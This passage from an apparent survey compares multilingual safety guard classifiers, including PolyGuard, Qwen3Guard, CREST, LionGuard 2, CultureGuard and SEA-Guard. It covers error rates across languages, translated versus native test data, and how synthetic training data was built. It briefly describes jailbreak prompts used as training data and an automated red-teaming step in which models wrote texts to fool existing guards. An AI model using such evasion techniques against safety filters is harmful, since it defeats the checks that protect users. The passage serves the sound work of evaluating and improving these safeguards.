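They tested a list of offensive words, an older toxicity classifier, PolyGuard, and the smallest and largest Qwen3Guard models. For each language, they compared each system's AUC with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same cases. The two measures are comparable because AUC equals balanced accuracy when a classifier gives only two scores.

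In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored 6 to 55 points below native speakers, a statistically significant gap. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators had labelled 55% of the harmless cases as hateful, and the fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch. PolyGuard's AUC of 0.87 in English was the highest of the 55, but English speakers scored 0.99.

PolyGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard did fairly well in nine languages (an average AUC of 0.81) but were close to guessing in Arabic and Hindi (0.54 to 0.59).

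| | Qwen3Guard (8 billion): harmless flagged (%) | Qwen3Guard: hate missed (%) | PolyGuard: harmless flagged (%) | PolyGuard: hate missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26 | 9 | 61 | 1 |
| Dutch | 25 | 10 | 59 | 2 |
| French | 30 | 12 | 63 | 5 |
| German | 31 | 16 | 65 | 6 |
| Italian | 26 | 11 | 59 | 1 |
| Mandarin | 23 | 24 | 61 | 6 |
| Polish | 31 | 19 | 64 | 3 |
| Portuguese | 26 | 12 | 64 | 4 |
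| Spanish | 31 | 9 | 64 | 4 |
| Arabic | 29 | 63 | 69 | 16 |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 20 | 77 | 57 | 40 |

PolyGuard flagged most harmless cases in every language and missed very few harmful ones outside Arabic and Hindi. Qwen3Guard flagged less than half as many harmless cases but missed more harmful ones. For both guards, the differences between languages in over-flagging were no larger than chance would produce, so PolyGuard's 69% in Arabic is weak evidence that it flags harmless text more often in Arabic than in other languages.

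The differences between languages in how much hate the classifiers missed are much too large to be due to chance. The gap between English and Hindi was 39 points for PolyGuard and 69 for Qwen3Guard, while chance alone would produce gaps of about 13 and 24 points. The chance figures are high because the hateful cases in each language come from only about 20 sentence templates.

Changing Qwen3Guard's mode would not help. Sabadin and colleagues counted only "unsafe" as a flag. When they also counted "controversial" for the smallest version, it flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless cases in ten of the languages.

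PolyGuard's Arabic results show that a translated test can miss a large weakness. On the translated responses in PolyGuardPrompts, its Arabic score was within a point of its English score and five points above its Spanish score. On the native-written cases, its AUC was 0.59 in Arabic and 0.82 in Spanish. The two results can both be correct because the tasks are different, but an operator who had seen only the translated test would have considered Arabic one of PolyGuard's best languages.

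Hindi is a less direct test of translated data, because machine translation normally produces Hindi in its own script, Devanagari, while the test cases use Latin letters. PolyGuard's training data may therefore contain few examples of Hindi in Latin letters, which is how many people type it. The older toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the same hateful Hindi cases, but it flagged 58% of the harmless ones, and its AUC of 0.64 was only somewhat better than the guards'.

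### How far to trust the result

Developers built these guards for chatbot conversations, but Sabadin and colleagues tested them on isolated statements presented as user prompts. A guard could reasonably flag a prompt that quotes hate speech. PolyGuard's over-flagging rate of around 60% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would block ordinary chatbot users.

This mismatch matters less for the gap between languages, because the task was the same in all eleven. But the cases were not translations of one another, so the Arabic ones may be harder. That is probably not the main reason for the gap, since native speakers did about as well in Arabic (0.86) as in Mandarin (0.85), where PolyGuard's AUC was 0.77.

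The researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops software to look for harmful behaviour across a conversation. Their paper argues that existing systems rely too much on how a message is worded, so they have a commercial interest in the result. But other researchers supplied the test cases and human labels, the models are open, and the team released its code and the result for every case, so anyone can rerun the test. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the guards may have seen some of the cases in training, which would have raised their scores.

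The conclusion that the guards rely on particular words is less certain than the error rates, because the hateful and harmless cases are not matched pairs that differ only in meaning. A low AUC shows that a guard can't separate the two groups, but it could fail for other reasons.

### Guard labels against human labels in four languages

None of the eleven languages is low-resource. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) used Qwen3Guard to measure how often chatbots gave unsafe answers. To check its labels, they compared them with human labels on answers to 50 harmful MultiJail prompts in each of four languages: Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. They also tested Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, with Llama Guard 3's instructions.

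| Agreement with human labels (%) | Qwen3Guard | Gemma 3 (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 100 | 88 |
| Bengali | 86 | 80 |
| Telugu | 86 | 76 |
| Swahili | 70 | 64 |

Korean has the third-largest share of Qwen3Guard's training data, while the other three languages are not among the 13 that Zhao and colleagues list separately. The Swahili result is based on only 50 answers, so the true figure could be from about 56% to 81%, but even 81% is well below the result for Korean.

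The human labels also depend on translation, because the annotators labelled GPT-5's Korean translations of answers in other languages. If GPT-5 softened a harmful Swahili answer, the guard would be marked wrong for labelling the original correctly. Korean answers needed no translation, which may have widened the difference.

Shin and Hwang used both judges to label the answers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and a comparison of the two still suggests a real weakness in Swahili.

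| Answers labelled unsafe (%) | Qwen3Guard | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 36 | 38 |
| Bengali | 37 | 43 |
| Telugu | 43 | 47 |
| Swahili | 15 | 56 |

Qwen3Guard and Gemma nearly agree in Korean, but in Swahili Gemma labelled almost four times as many answers unsafe as Qwen3Guard did. Llama looks safest in Swahili by Qwen3Guard's labels but least safe in Swahili by Gemma's. Neither judge is reliable enough in Swahili to show which is right, so a developer would need Swahili speakers to label the answers.

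## CREST and LionGuard 2: small classifiers built on multilingual text representations

In most of its 119 languages, Qwen3Guard probably relies on cross-lingual transfer, where training in one language improves a model's performance in another. CREST and LionGuard 2 rely on the same effect but are much smaller. Each is a classifier built on an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. CREST is meant to cover 100 languages and was trained on translated English prompts. LionGuard 2 covers the languages of Singapore and was trained mostly on local online comments.

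### How training in one language can help another

CREST uses XLM-R, an encoder trained to fill in missing words in unlabelled text from 100 languages. All the languages share one network and one vocabulary of word fragments. Names, numbers and borrowed words appear in many languages, which encourages the network to reuse the same features across them. As a result, a sentence and its translation often get similar embeddings, even though the training data didn't mark which sentences were translations of each other.

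A simple classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(w · e + b)

Here e is the embedding, w is the set of weights, b is a constant, and σ again converts the total into a probability.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one that tracks threats and one that tracks the language. Training on English sets the weights to 4 and 0, and b to −2. An English threat with the embedding (0.9, 0.1) gets a total of 1.6, or a probability of 0.83. Its Hindi translation, at (0.8, 0.9), gets a probability of 0.77, even though the classifier's training data included no Hindi. If the encoder represents Tamil less accurately and puts the Tamil translation at (0.4, 0.9), the probability is 0.40, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 misses the threat.

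Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning. But the example shows that a classifier can transfer between languages with quite different embeddings, as long as those embeddings agree on the features the classifier uses. It also shows that transfer depends on how well the encoder already represents the language.

### Choosing 13 languages to stand for 100

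In *CREST* (2025), Bansal and Mishra translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 of XLM-R's languages. They averaged each language's prompt embeddings, then used a standard algorithm to sort the 100 averages into eight clusters. Many of the groupings make sense, such as Hindi with 15 other South Asian languages. Others are odd. Malay and Indonesian are closely related but are in different clusters, and Esperanto is with Filipino, Indonesian and Javanese.

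The researchers chose one to three well-resourced languages from each cluster: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Filipino, Finnish, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Tamil and Vietnamese. They took about 30,000 human-labeled English training examples from Aegis 2.0, a public dataset, and machine-translated them into the other 12 languages. The translations kept the labels of the English originals, giving up to 390,000 examples in total. The researchers then trained two versions of XLM-R on these examples, CREST-Base with 279 million parameters and CREST-Large with 560 million.

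### Transfer to 11 untrained languages

Bansal and Mishra tested CREST on six sets of prompts in English and in 11 languages it had no safety training in: Afrikaans, Galician, Georgian, Hausa, Icelandic, Javanese, Marathi, Pashto, Sinhala, Slovenian and Thai. CREST-Large's F1 averaged 86.3 in English and 84.8 across the other 11 languages, with a low average of 82.6 in Icelandic. CREST-Base averaged 83.7 in English and 81.5 across the others.

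The very small language gap in these scores may be misleading, because four of the six test sets contain only harmful prompts. A guard cannot raise a false alarm on those sets, so its F1 depends only on how many prompts it catches. If half of the prompts in the other two sets are harmful, a guard that flagged everything would average 88.9 across the six sets, higher than CREST-Large's average in English or any of the 11 languages.

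Separating the two kinds of test gives a different picture.

| CREST-Large's F1 | English | 11 untrained languages (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Four sets with only harmful prompts | 88.7 | 88.4 |
| JBB-Behaviors (harmful and harmless) | 78.1 | 73.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 test set (harmful and harmless) | 85.2 | 81.3 |

The gap is close to zero on the sets with only harmful prompts and about four points on the sets that also include harmless ones, so CREST probably flags more harmless prompts in other languages than in English. The pattern is clearest in Thai. Judging by its F1 scores on one of the harmful-only sets, CREST-Large caught 79% of prompts in Thai and 71% in English, yet its F1 on JBB-Behaviors was almost ten points lower in Thai. Even in English, its F1 was only 69.8 on XSTest, a set of prompts meant to expose over-flagging.

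Every non-English version of these six sets is also a machine translation. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this limits what the scores can show, especially in low-resource languages. As with X-Guard, the same kinds of software translated both the training data and the tests, which probably raised the scores.

### Hindi as a substitute for Sindhi and Assamese

A developer with a limited budget has to decide whether to collect data in a low-resource language or rely on a related language with more data. To study this, Bansal and Mishra trained separate models on Hindi, Kannada and Sindhi and tested each on 15 South Asian languages. The average F1 was 85.6 for the Hindi model, 84.8 for the Kannada model and 78.0 for the Sindhi model.

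They also compared the Hindi model with models trained directly on two low-resource languages.

| F1 in the target language | Trained on Hindi | Trained on the language itself |
|---|---|---|
| Sindhi | 86.11 | 85.59 |
| Assamese | 83.91 | 84.65 |

Both differences are under a point, so training on Hindi worked about as well as training directly on Sindhi or Assamese. This suggests that developers gain little by translating English examples into another related language. It is much weaker evidence about examples written by native speakers, because the Sindhi and Assamese training data was machine-translated.

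### Do the clusters matter?

Another experiment compared training on Hindi, on Chinese and on both, using six languages from each of their clusters.

| Average F1 | Trained on Hindi | Trained on Chinese | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian languages | 86.3 | 82.7 | 87.6 |
| East and Southeast Asian languages | 85.1 | 85.8 | 87.4 |

Training within the cluster added 3.6 points for the South Asian languages but less than one point for the others. Adding the second language raised both averages, but the gains came entirely from the test sets with only harmful prompts. On both sets that include harmless prompts, the model trained on both languages did slightly worse than the one trained on the cluster's own language, so it may simply have flagged more prompts.

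These results show that transfer works and that a related language can help. But Bansal and Mishra did not compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen another way, or with English alone, so we can't tell from the results whether the eight clusters are a good way to choose training languages.

### Two cultural tests

Bansal and Mishra also tested CREST on two datasets with regional content. On IndicSafe, a South Asian set, CREST-Large's F1 was 81.8 in the original languages and 84.9 on an English translation. PolyGuard's F1 on the English version was 91.4, so an operator with a good translator might do better running PolyGuard on translations of these prompts.

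CREST-Large scored 56.8 on a benchmark of culturally loaded questions, below CREST-Base (69.4) and the larger PolyGuard (75.7) but above Llama Guard (26.9). All the questions count as harmful, so CREST-Large's score means that it caught about 40% of them.

A language model wrote the questions in this benchmark, which Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) created for *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*. Software then filtered the questions for toxicity, and seven students per culture checked whether they were harmful. The published examples, such as a question about how "Arab xenophobia" stops people from embracing new ideas, are in English. Bansal and Mishra nonetheless call the benchmark naturally collected and treat the low score as a sign of what machine translation misses.

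The low score therefore mainly reflects the kind of content being tested. CREST was trained on prompts that mostly ask for help with something dangerous or contain open abuse. It often misses questions that assume a stereotype, and better transfer between languages would not fix that.

Both researchers work for Repello AI, a security company that Mishra co-founded and that sells filters for AI systems, according to Outlook Business' *Repello AI Raises $1.2 Mn to Advance Red Teaming*. They have released the translated datasets and CREST-Base, so others can check that version. They had not released CREST-Large, which has the better headline scores, when they published the paper.

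### LionGuard 2's local training data

LionGuard 2 also depends on transfer, but its developers started from local text. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe it as a guard for English, Singlish, Chinese, Malay and, in part, Tamil. Most of the team works for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

LionGuard 2 sends each text to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which returns 3,072 numbers. A classifier with 0.85 million parameters uses these numbers to give a score for overall harm and separate scores for hate, sexual content, self-harm, insults, violence and other misconduct. Some categories have two levels. For hate, one score covers discriminatory remarks or worse and the other covers only hate speech, and the second can never exceed the first. Training changes only the classifier and takes under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

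The training set has 26,207 texts. About 78% are comments from Singaporean forums, and another 8% are comments that GPT-4o mini rewrote as chatbot requests. The rest come from English datasets. Chinese, Malay and Tamil words appear only where people mixed them into Singlish.

Language models labelled all the training data. To choose the models, the team had six people and six models label the same texts, then checked whether each model agreed with the people at least as well as a typical person agreed with the others. They picked Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and discarded any training text on which the three disagreed. The labelling instructions follow Singapore's rules. For example, the models label abuse about someone's sexuality as an insult rather than hate speech, because sexuality is not a protected trait there.

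Local data mattered far more than the amount of data. The classifier's average F1 was 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments, 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets, and 81.5 when trained on both. In an early test, the team also fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, a much larger model, on Singlish data, and its F1 on a Singlish benchmark rose from about 55 to 90. An embedding classifier trained on the same data scored 86.

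### RabakBench and its four languages

That benchmark is RabakBench, which the same team presented in *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Of its 1,341 Singlish texts, some are forum comments, some are comments that the researchers adapted into requests, and the remaining 22% come from automated red-teaming. In the red-teaming, one model wrote texts to fool existing guards, another suggested improvements, and a person removed anything that didn't sound like real Singlish. The three models that labelled LionGuard 2's training data also labelled RabakBench.

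GPT-4o mini translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, guided by examples that native speakers had written or selected. The translations kept the labels of the Singlish originals.

| F1 on RabakBench | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
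| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| Flagging every text | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 |

The LionGuard 2 paper gives its Chinese and Malay scores in both orders. The order above fits the other guards' results.

LionGuard 2 did best in Singlish and Chinese, but Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard were ahead in Malay and Tamil. F1 is not very informative here because about 77% of the texts are harmful. Flagging every text scores 86.8 (last row), and LionGuard 2 beats that by only about a point in its two best languages.

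The test also favours LionGuard 2 in two ways. The guard learned from the same three models that supplied the correct answers, and the red-teaming targeted older systems, including Llama Guard 3 and the first version of LionGuard.

Some of the labels are debatable. Chua and colleagues criticise guards for treating "jump down MRT track", a common expression of frustration about failing at something, as a serious self-harm risk. But their instructions to the labelling models use a sentence with that phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts, a milder level that still counts as harmful. A guard that flags the phrase may therefore match the benchmark's label.

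RabakBench scores may also be a poor guide to how classifiers perform on chatbot traffic. Tasawong and colleagues point out that its texts come from forums and mostly reflect how people talk to each other.

### Why Tamil is harder

Tan and colleagues tried to improve LionGuard 2's performance in Tamil by having GPT-4o mini translate the Singlish comments. They tested the results on RabakBench and two other Singaporean test sets.

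| Training data | RabakBench (Tamil F1) | SGHateCheck (Tamil F1) | SGToxicGuard (Tamil F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish with some English (the final version) | 66.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| Singlish only | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Singlish with translated Malay and Tamil | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
| Translated Tamil only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |

The translations made the guard much worse, even on RabakBench, whose Tamil texts the same model had translated with better instructions. The team's manual review suggested that the translations often lost the original text's toxicity or got its context wrong, which would leave some harmless translations labelled harmful.

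PolyGuard and CREST did well with translated data, but they translated ordinary English rather than Singlish slang, and they retrained the whole model. LionGuard 2 keeps its encoder fixed, so more Tamil training data cannot improve how the encoder represents Tamil.

That representation seems weak. Chua and colleagues used the encoder to compare 20 Singlish sentences with translations that native speakers had approved. Average similarity was 0.73 for Malay, 0.67 for Chinese and only 0.31 for Tamil, on a scale where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

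Similarity is only part of the explanation. Two other encoders placed English text closer to its Malay and Tamil translations than OpenAI's did, but classifiers built on them were less accurate in both languages. As in the two-number example, accuracy depends on whether the encoder represents the features that indicate harm in the same way across languages. A developer choosing an encoder therefore has to test it on labelled safety data.

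Native speakers rated RabakBench's machine translations 2.5 out of 5 in Tamil, compared with 3.8 in Chinese and 4.1 in Malay. The poor Tamil translations could also have lowered LionGuard 2's score in that language, although Qwen3Guard reached 83.3 on the same texts.

### Native-written cases and an outside test

Native speakers also wrote 391 test cases for LionGuard 2, including slang, altered spellings and harmless requests with alarming words.

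| Accuracy (%) | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 40.7 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 81.2 | 70.5 | 66.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 44.4 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| Flagging every case | 83.8 | 83.7 | 66.7 |

LionGuard 2 got fewer than half of the native-written Tamil cases right, so its weakness in Tamil is not just a result of bad test translations. It led the other systems in Chinese and Malay, but these sets also consist mostly of harmful cases. They have only 19 harmless cases in Chinese and 27 in Malay, too few to estimate how often the guard would block ordinary users.

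An outside test suggests that LionGuard 2 would often flag harmless texts. In the paper that introduced SEA-Guard, Tasawong and colleagues tested it in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. It flagged 34% of harmless texts on average, compared with 13% for the smallest Llama Guard 3, and the two had almost the same F1 (60.5 and 59.8). LionGuard 2 was not designed for several of these languages, such as Thai and Burmese, but it also flagged 41% of the harmless texts in English, which it does support, and 39% in Tamil.

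### Use in the Singapore government

LionGuard 2 runs on AI Guardian, a Singapore government platform open only to internal government applications. Government developers can use the classifier to screen both prompts and responses. Tan and colleagues recommend adding human oversight where mistakes would be serious. They do not report error rates from live traffic.

The guard also depends on a company that can change or withdraw the encoder. Each encoder produces different numbers for the same text, so a new one requires retraining the classifier and testing every language again. GovTech Singapore has already changed encoders once, for LionGuard 2.1, which uses one from Google. The scores above are for the version with OpenAI's encoder and may not apply to LionGuard 2.1, particularly in Tamil, where the choice of encoder made a large difference.

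## CultureGuard and SEA-Guard: synthetic data written for local cultures

LionGuard 2 gained far more from Singaporean comments than from public English datasets, but few places have local comments ready to label. Two projects had language models write the local examples instead. CultureGuard, from the chip company NVIDIA, rewrites English examples for another culture before translating them. SEA-Guard, a family of guards for Southeast Asia, starts with prompts that a model wrote about local topics.

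### From an English joke to a Hindi training example

*CultureGuard* starts from Aegis 2.0, the human-labelled English dataset that CREST's developers also translated. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model first sorts the prompts into general ones, such as a request for the steps to rob a house, and those tied to a particular region or group, such as a request for another joke about Jews. GPT-4o agreed with 95% of these classifications.

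Another model, Mixtral, then rewrites the joke prompt for each target culture. The team instructs it to change names, places, food and festivals while keeping the prompt exactly as harmful. For India, the prompt becomes a request for another joke about Sardars, a common name for Sikh men. Mixtral writes in English because the team found that open models were weaker in other languages. The team chose Mixtral partly because it does not refuse harmful text.

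Rewriting can still change how harmful a prompt is, so four models label the new version: NVIDIA's own English guard, PolyGuard and two general LLMs. The team keeps the prompt only if the majority label matches the original one. They then use Google's translation service to translate it into Hindi and back, and discard it if the English guard labels the two English versions differently. For example, "Sardar" also means "leader", so a prompt that came back as a request for a joke about leaders might fail this check. Finally, a language model rates each translation for qualities such as fluency and accuracy, and the team removes any that score below 3.5 out of 5.

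The team did this for Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. It also added translations of about 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a chatbot's safeguards. The final set has 386,661 samples in nine languages, including English, or about 43,000 per language.

The round-trip check discards some good samples because it cannot distinguish errors in the Hindi from errors introduced when translating back into English. Some adaptations are also shallow. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average, and the team found that Mixtral sometimes returned the text unchanged or replaced only surface details.

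### What translation added and what adaptation added

The NVIDIA team could compare its guard with an earlier English-only one that uses the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the same English dataset. PolyGuard's and Qwen3Guard's developers had no such English-only guard. Across eight tests, the average F1 was 64.2 for the English guard and 81.7 after training on plain translations. Cultural adaptation raised it to 82.8, and adding the jailbreaks and quality filter raised it to 84.2. PolyGuard scored 83.1.

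RTP-LX is the best of the outside tests for judging cultural adaptation, because people translated and annotated its toxic prompts with local culture in mind.

| F1 on RTP-LX | English data only | Plain translations | With cultural adaptation | Final CultureGuard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 96.2 | 91.6 |
| Arabic | 24.5 | 85.9 | 84.2 | 88.9 | 82.8 |
| Chinese | 77.5 | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.4 | 91.3 |
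| French | 79.5 | 93.3 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 90.4 |
| German | 74.7 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.3 | 90.4 |
| Hindi | 59.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 90.3 | 80.5 |
| Japanese | 58.4 | 91.7 | 92.3 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Spanish | 83.1 | 92.1 | 91.9 | 91.6 | 89.7 |
| Thai | 43.6 | 81.2 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 76.7 |

Plain translations raised the average score outside English from 62.6 to 89.6. Cultural adaptation lowered it to 89.0, with the largest drop in Thai. Across all eight tests, adaptation added 1.1 points, but most of that gain came from PolyGuardPrompts and XSafety, which are translations of English prompts. The team reports no repeat training runs, so a gain this small could be due to chance.

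Cultural adaptation raised F1 on prompts from 93.0 to 94.8 in the culturally specific part of the team's own test set. PolyGuard, which had no cultural adaptation, scored 95.1 on the same prompts, level with the final CultureGuard. However, PolyGuard had an advantage because it was one of the four models that checked the labels. On responses, CultureGuard scored 93.5 and PolyGuard scored 85.7.

PolyGuard scored lower on these cultural prompts in English (88.8) than in any other language. The label check removed debatable prompts from the adapted versions, but the English originals seem to have kept theirs, so the lower score probably doesn't mean that the language gap has reversed.

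### Languages outside the training data

To test how well training carries over to other languages, the NVIDIA team trained guards on two to twelve languages and tested each guard on 17. The guard trained only on English and Hindi had an average F1 of 79.1 on prompts in the team's own test. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised the average to 84.3, but going from four languages to nine raised it only to 85.0.

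The published averages imply that the nine-language guard scored 84 to 85 on the eight languages it was not trained on, about the same as on the nine it was trained on. The eight include Danish, Hebrew and Korean, which have far more digital text than a language like Hausa. The test prompts are also translations, so the result is weak evidence of how well the guard handles messages written by native speakers of low-resource languages in those languages.

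### How SEA-Guard's prompts begin

CultureGuard can only adapt harms already in the English data. Tasawong and colleagues avoided this limit in SEA-Guard by starting from a local topic. Their software combines one of seven countries with one of 53 topics, one of eight chatbot uses and one of three labels (safe, sensitive or harmful), favouring choices that are still rare in the dataset. One combination specifies sensitive prompts about Singapore that ask for a recommendation involving religious food prohibitions.

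A language model expands this short request into guidelines like those for human annotators. The Singapore guidelines name three religions, define levels of sensitivity, call for real neighbourhoods and dishes, and include sample prompts. Detailed guidelines can make the results more varied. They also make the model that writes the prompts less likely to refuse, which it often does when asked directly for harmful text.

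The model that writes the prompts is SEA-LION, whose scores on SEA-SafeguardBench improved when the researchers specified which country a prompt concerned. It writes as six personas: a foreigner and locals from five generations, the youngest aged 6 to 12. For each persona, it writes one prompt in English and one in the local language, so every request yields 12 prompts. The instructions have to be this specific because neighbouring countries practise shared customs differently. For instance, the Buddhist bathing ritual comes at the beginning of the Songkran festival in Myanmar but at the end in Thailand.

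Some of the guidelines define sensitivity very broadly. One sample prompt, classed as moderately sensitive, asks for a restaurant with halal options near Raffles Place in Singapore. Most people would call this prompt safe, so the labelling step has to identify such cases.

### Ten labels for every sample

Models that reason once before labelling a text tend to be overconfident. SEA-Guard's labelling model therefore reasons through each prompt ten times, with some randomness, and chooses one of five labels each time. The researchers give each label a severity from 0 to 1 and average the results:

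harm score = sum over labels of (severity × share of passes)

Suppose the ten passes on one prompt come out as follows.

| Label | Severity | Passes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between safe and sensitive | 0.25 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Sensitive | 0.5 | 3 | 0.150 |
| Between sensitive and harmful | 0.75 | 4 | 0.300 |
| Harmful | 1 | 2 | 0.200 |
| Total | | 10 | 0.675 |

A score below 0.33 counts as safe, one above 0.66 as harmful, and anything in between as sensitive. This prompt is therefore labelled harmful, but if one of the two "harmful" passes had been one step milder, the score would have been 0.65 and the label "sensitive". Ten new passes would typically change this score by about 0.07, so prompts near a boundary could get either label.

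The researchers tested the method on SEA-SafeguardBench's content-generation set, using SEA-LION as the labelling model.

| AUPRC | Prompts, English | Prompts, local languages | Responses, English | Responses, local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label without reasoning | 59.8 | 58.2 | 54.0 | 46.2 |
| One reasoning pass | 63.9 | 62.7 | 72.6 | 68.6 |
| Ten passes | 68.2 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 70.4 |
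| Forty passes | 68.5 | 66.5 | 74.9 | 71.2 |

Most of the gain on responses comes from a single reasoning pass, while on prompts, repeating the reasoning adds nearly as much as the first pass. The method is over a hundred times slower than a guard that reasons once, so it is suitable for labelling training data but not for checking live messages.

### Removing bad and predictable samples

Three more classifiers, each also run ten times, check whether a prompt fits the requested country, topic and use. The researchers removed prompts with the wrong label or country, and prompts that missed both the topic and the use. For example, they would remove the halal question if the labelling model called it safe, because they had requested sensitive prompts. About a million samples per language remained. The three classifiers check only the English version of each prompt, and the result is applied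 to the local version, so they cannot detect a garbled Burmese sentence.

Synthetic data can also teach a guard to rely on wording. Safe examples are often questions and harmful ones are often commands, so a guard could learn to label by sentence type. To find such samples, the researchers built a simple classifier that records which words a text contains and ignores their order. Each word's weight for a label depends on how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict:

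weight = p(word, label) × log [p(word, label) ÷ (p(word) × p(label))]

Suppose half of all prompts are harmful and 10% of all prompts contain the word "write". If the word were unrelated to harm, 5% of prompts would be harmful and contain it, and its weight would be zero. If 8% of prompts are harmful and contain it, the weight is 0.08 × log(1.6), or about 0.04, and "write" counts as evidence of harm.

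The researchers removed the 0.2% of samples that this classifier guessed most confidently, recalculated the weights and repeated the process. This left about 870,000 samples per language, which implies around 70 rounds. Guards trained on this smaller set performed about as well as those trained on the full million, so pruning reduced training work but did not clearly improve accuracy. A guard trained on only 200,000 samples per language also had a competitive average score, but the researchers found that smaller sets covered rare and culturally specific cases poorly.

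### The check by native speakers

Thirty-two native speakers who grew up in the region each reviewed 100 samples. They rated 79.51% as high quality, with a correct label and natural writing. Another 12.25% had correct labels but borderline writing, and 8.24% were poor in both respects.

Most of the poor samples were in Burmese. The text sometimes mixed in Thai or English, which made the label wrong. Four of the 32 reviewers checked Burmese. If "most" means more than half, at least a third of the Burmese samples they checked were poor.

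Even so, SEA-Guard did better than Qwen3Guard in Burmese. The 12-billion-parameter SEA-Guard scored an AUPRC of 92.1 on SEA-SafeguardBench's general prompts, compared with 88.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

### Results on a benchmark by the same team

The five people who built SEA-Guard also built SEA-SafeguardBench, its main test. The training data covers the same countries as the benchmark and uses the same three labels. The team used the benchmark to compare different numbers of labelling passes and kept the base models that did well on the test sets. SEA-Guard's lead over other guards would therefore probably be smaller on a new test.

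| AUPRC, English / local languages | In-the-wild prompts | Content-generation prompts | Content-generation responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (27 billion parameters) | 98.0 / 96.0 | 58.7 / 59.4 | 62.8 / 58.2 |
| PolyGuard (7 billion) | 98.6 / 94.9 | 53.8 / 41.0 | 67.9 / 61.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 98.7 / 98.0 | 54.2 / 47.6 | 74.4 / 71.1 |
| SEA-Guard (4 billion) | 99.3 / 98.8 | 58.3 / 61.2 | 73.7 / 69.4 |
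| SEA-Guard (12 billion) | 99.5 / 99.0 | 59.7 / 61.7 | 75.4 / 73.2 |

On content-generation prompts, the larger SEA-Guard scores slightly higher in the local languages than in English, while PolyGuard scores almost 13 points lower in them than in English. SEA-Guard has therefore closed the language gap on these prompts, but its English score is only one point above ShieldGemma's. The best general LLMs in the original benchmark still score higher without guard training, though they are more than twice the size of the largest SEA-Guard.

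The differences are smaller on tests that other teams built. On SEALS, a set of English prompts that Google's service translated into Southeast Asian languages, the 12-billion-parameter SEA-Guard scored 96.9 in the local languages and Qwen3Guard scored 94.4. On SafeQA, a set of English responses, Qwen3Guard scored slightly higher, 97.7 to 97.3.

Tasawong and colleagues did not train a version of SEA-Guard on translated English data. SEA-Guard's training set is at least three times the size of PolyGuard's, and two of its three base models already had extra training on Southeast Asian text. Either difference could explain part of SEA-Guard's lead over PolyGuard. In early experiments, the researchers also tried adding general safety data, which can raise scores on general tests but lowered scores on cultural ones.

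### Behaviour at the default threshold

SEA-Guard's advantage is clearer on the in-the-wild prompts at the default threshold. Judging by the F1 scores, the largest SEA-Guard caught roughly 84% of harmful prompts in the local languages, compared with 76% for Qwen3Guard and 54% for Llama Guard 3. All three flagged less than 2% of the harmless ones.

SEA-Guard flagged 49% of the local-language content-generation prompts that the benchmark counts as safe, compared with 46% for Qwen3Guard and 16% for Llama Guard 3. The three had similar F1 scores, between 44 and 47. Many of the prompts SEA-Guard flagged may be "sensitive" ones, which an operator might want to review anyway. But it also flagged 30% of the harmless general prompts in English, compared with 12% for Llama Guard 3, so many operators would need to raise its threshold.

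SEA-Guard's scores matched human severity ratings more closely than the scores of the other guards tested. But it scored many sensitive prompts about the same as safe or harmful ones, which limits how well any threshold can separate the three groups.

### How often localising changes the label

*MrGuard* includes a small human check of whether labels still hold after this kind of rewriting. It used GPT-4o-mini to turn English prompts into a plain translation, a local variant with slang, places or institutions, and a harder variant meant to be difficult to translate back into English. All three were supposed to keep the original label.

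One native speaker per language then rated 100 sentences. A rating of 0 meant the label had changed, 1 meant the label was still right but the meaning had changed, and 2 meant both were preserved.

| Average rating | Arabic | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.90 |
| Local variant | 1.67 | 1.73 | 1.91 |
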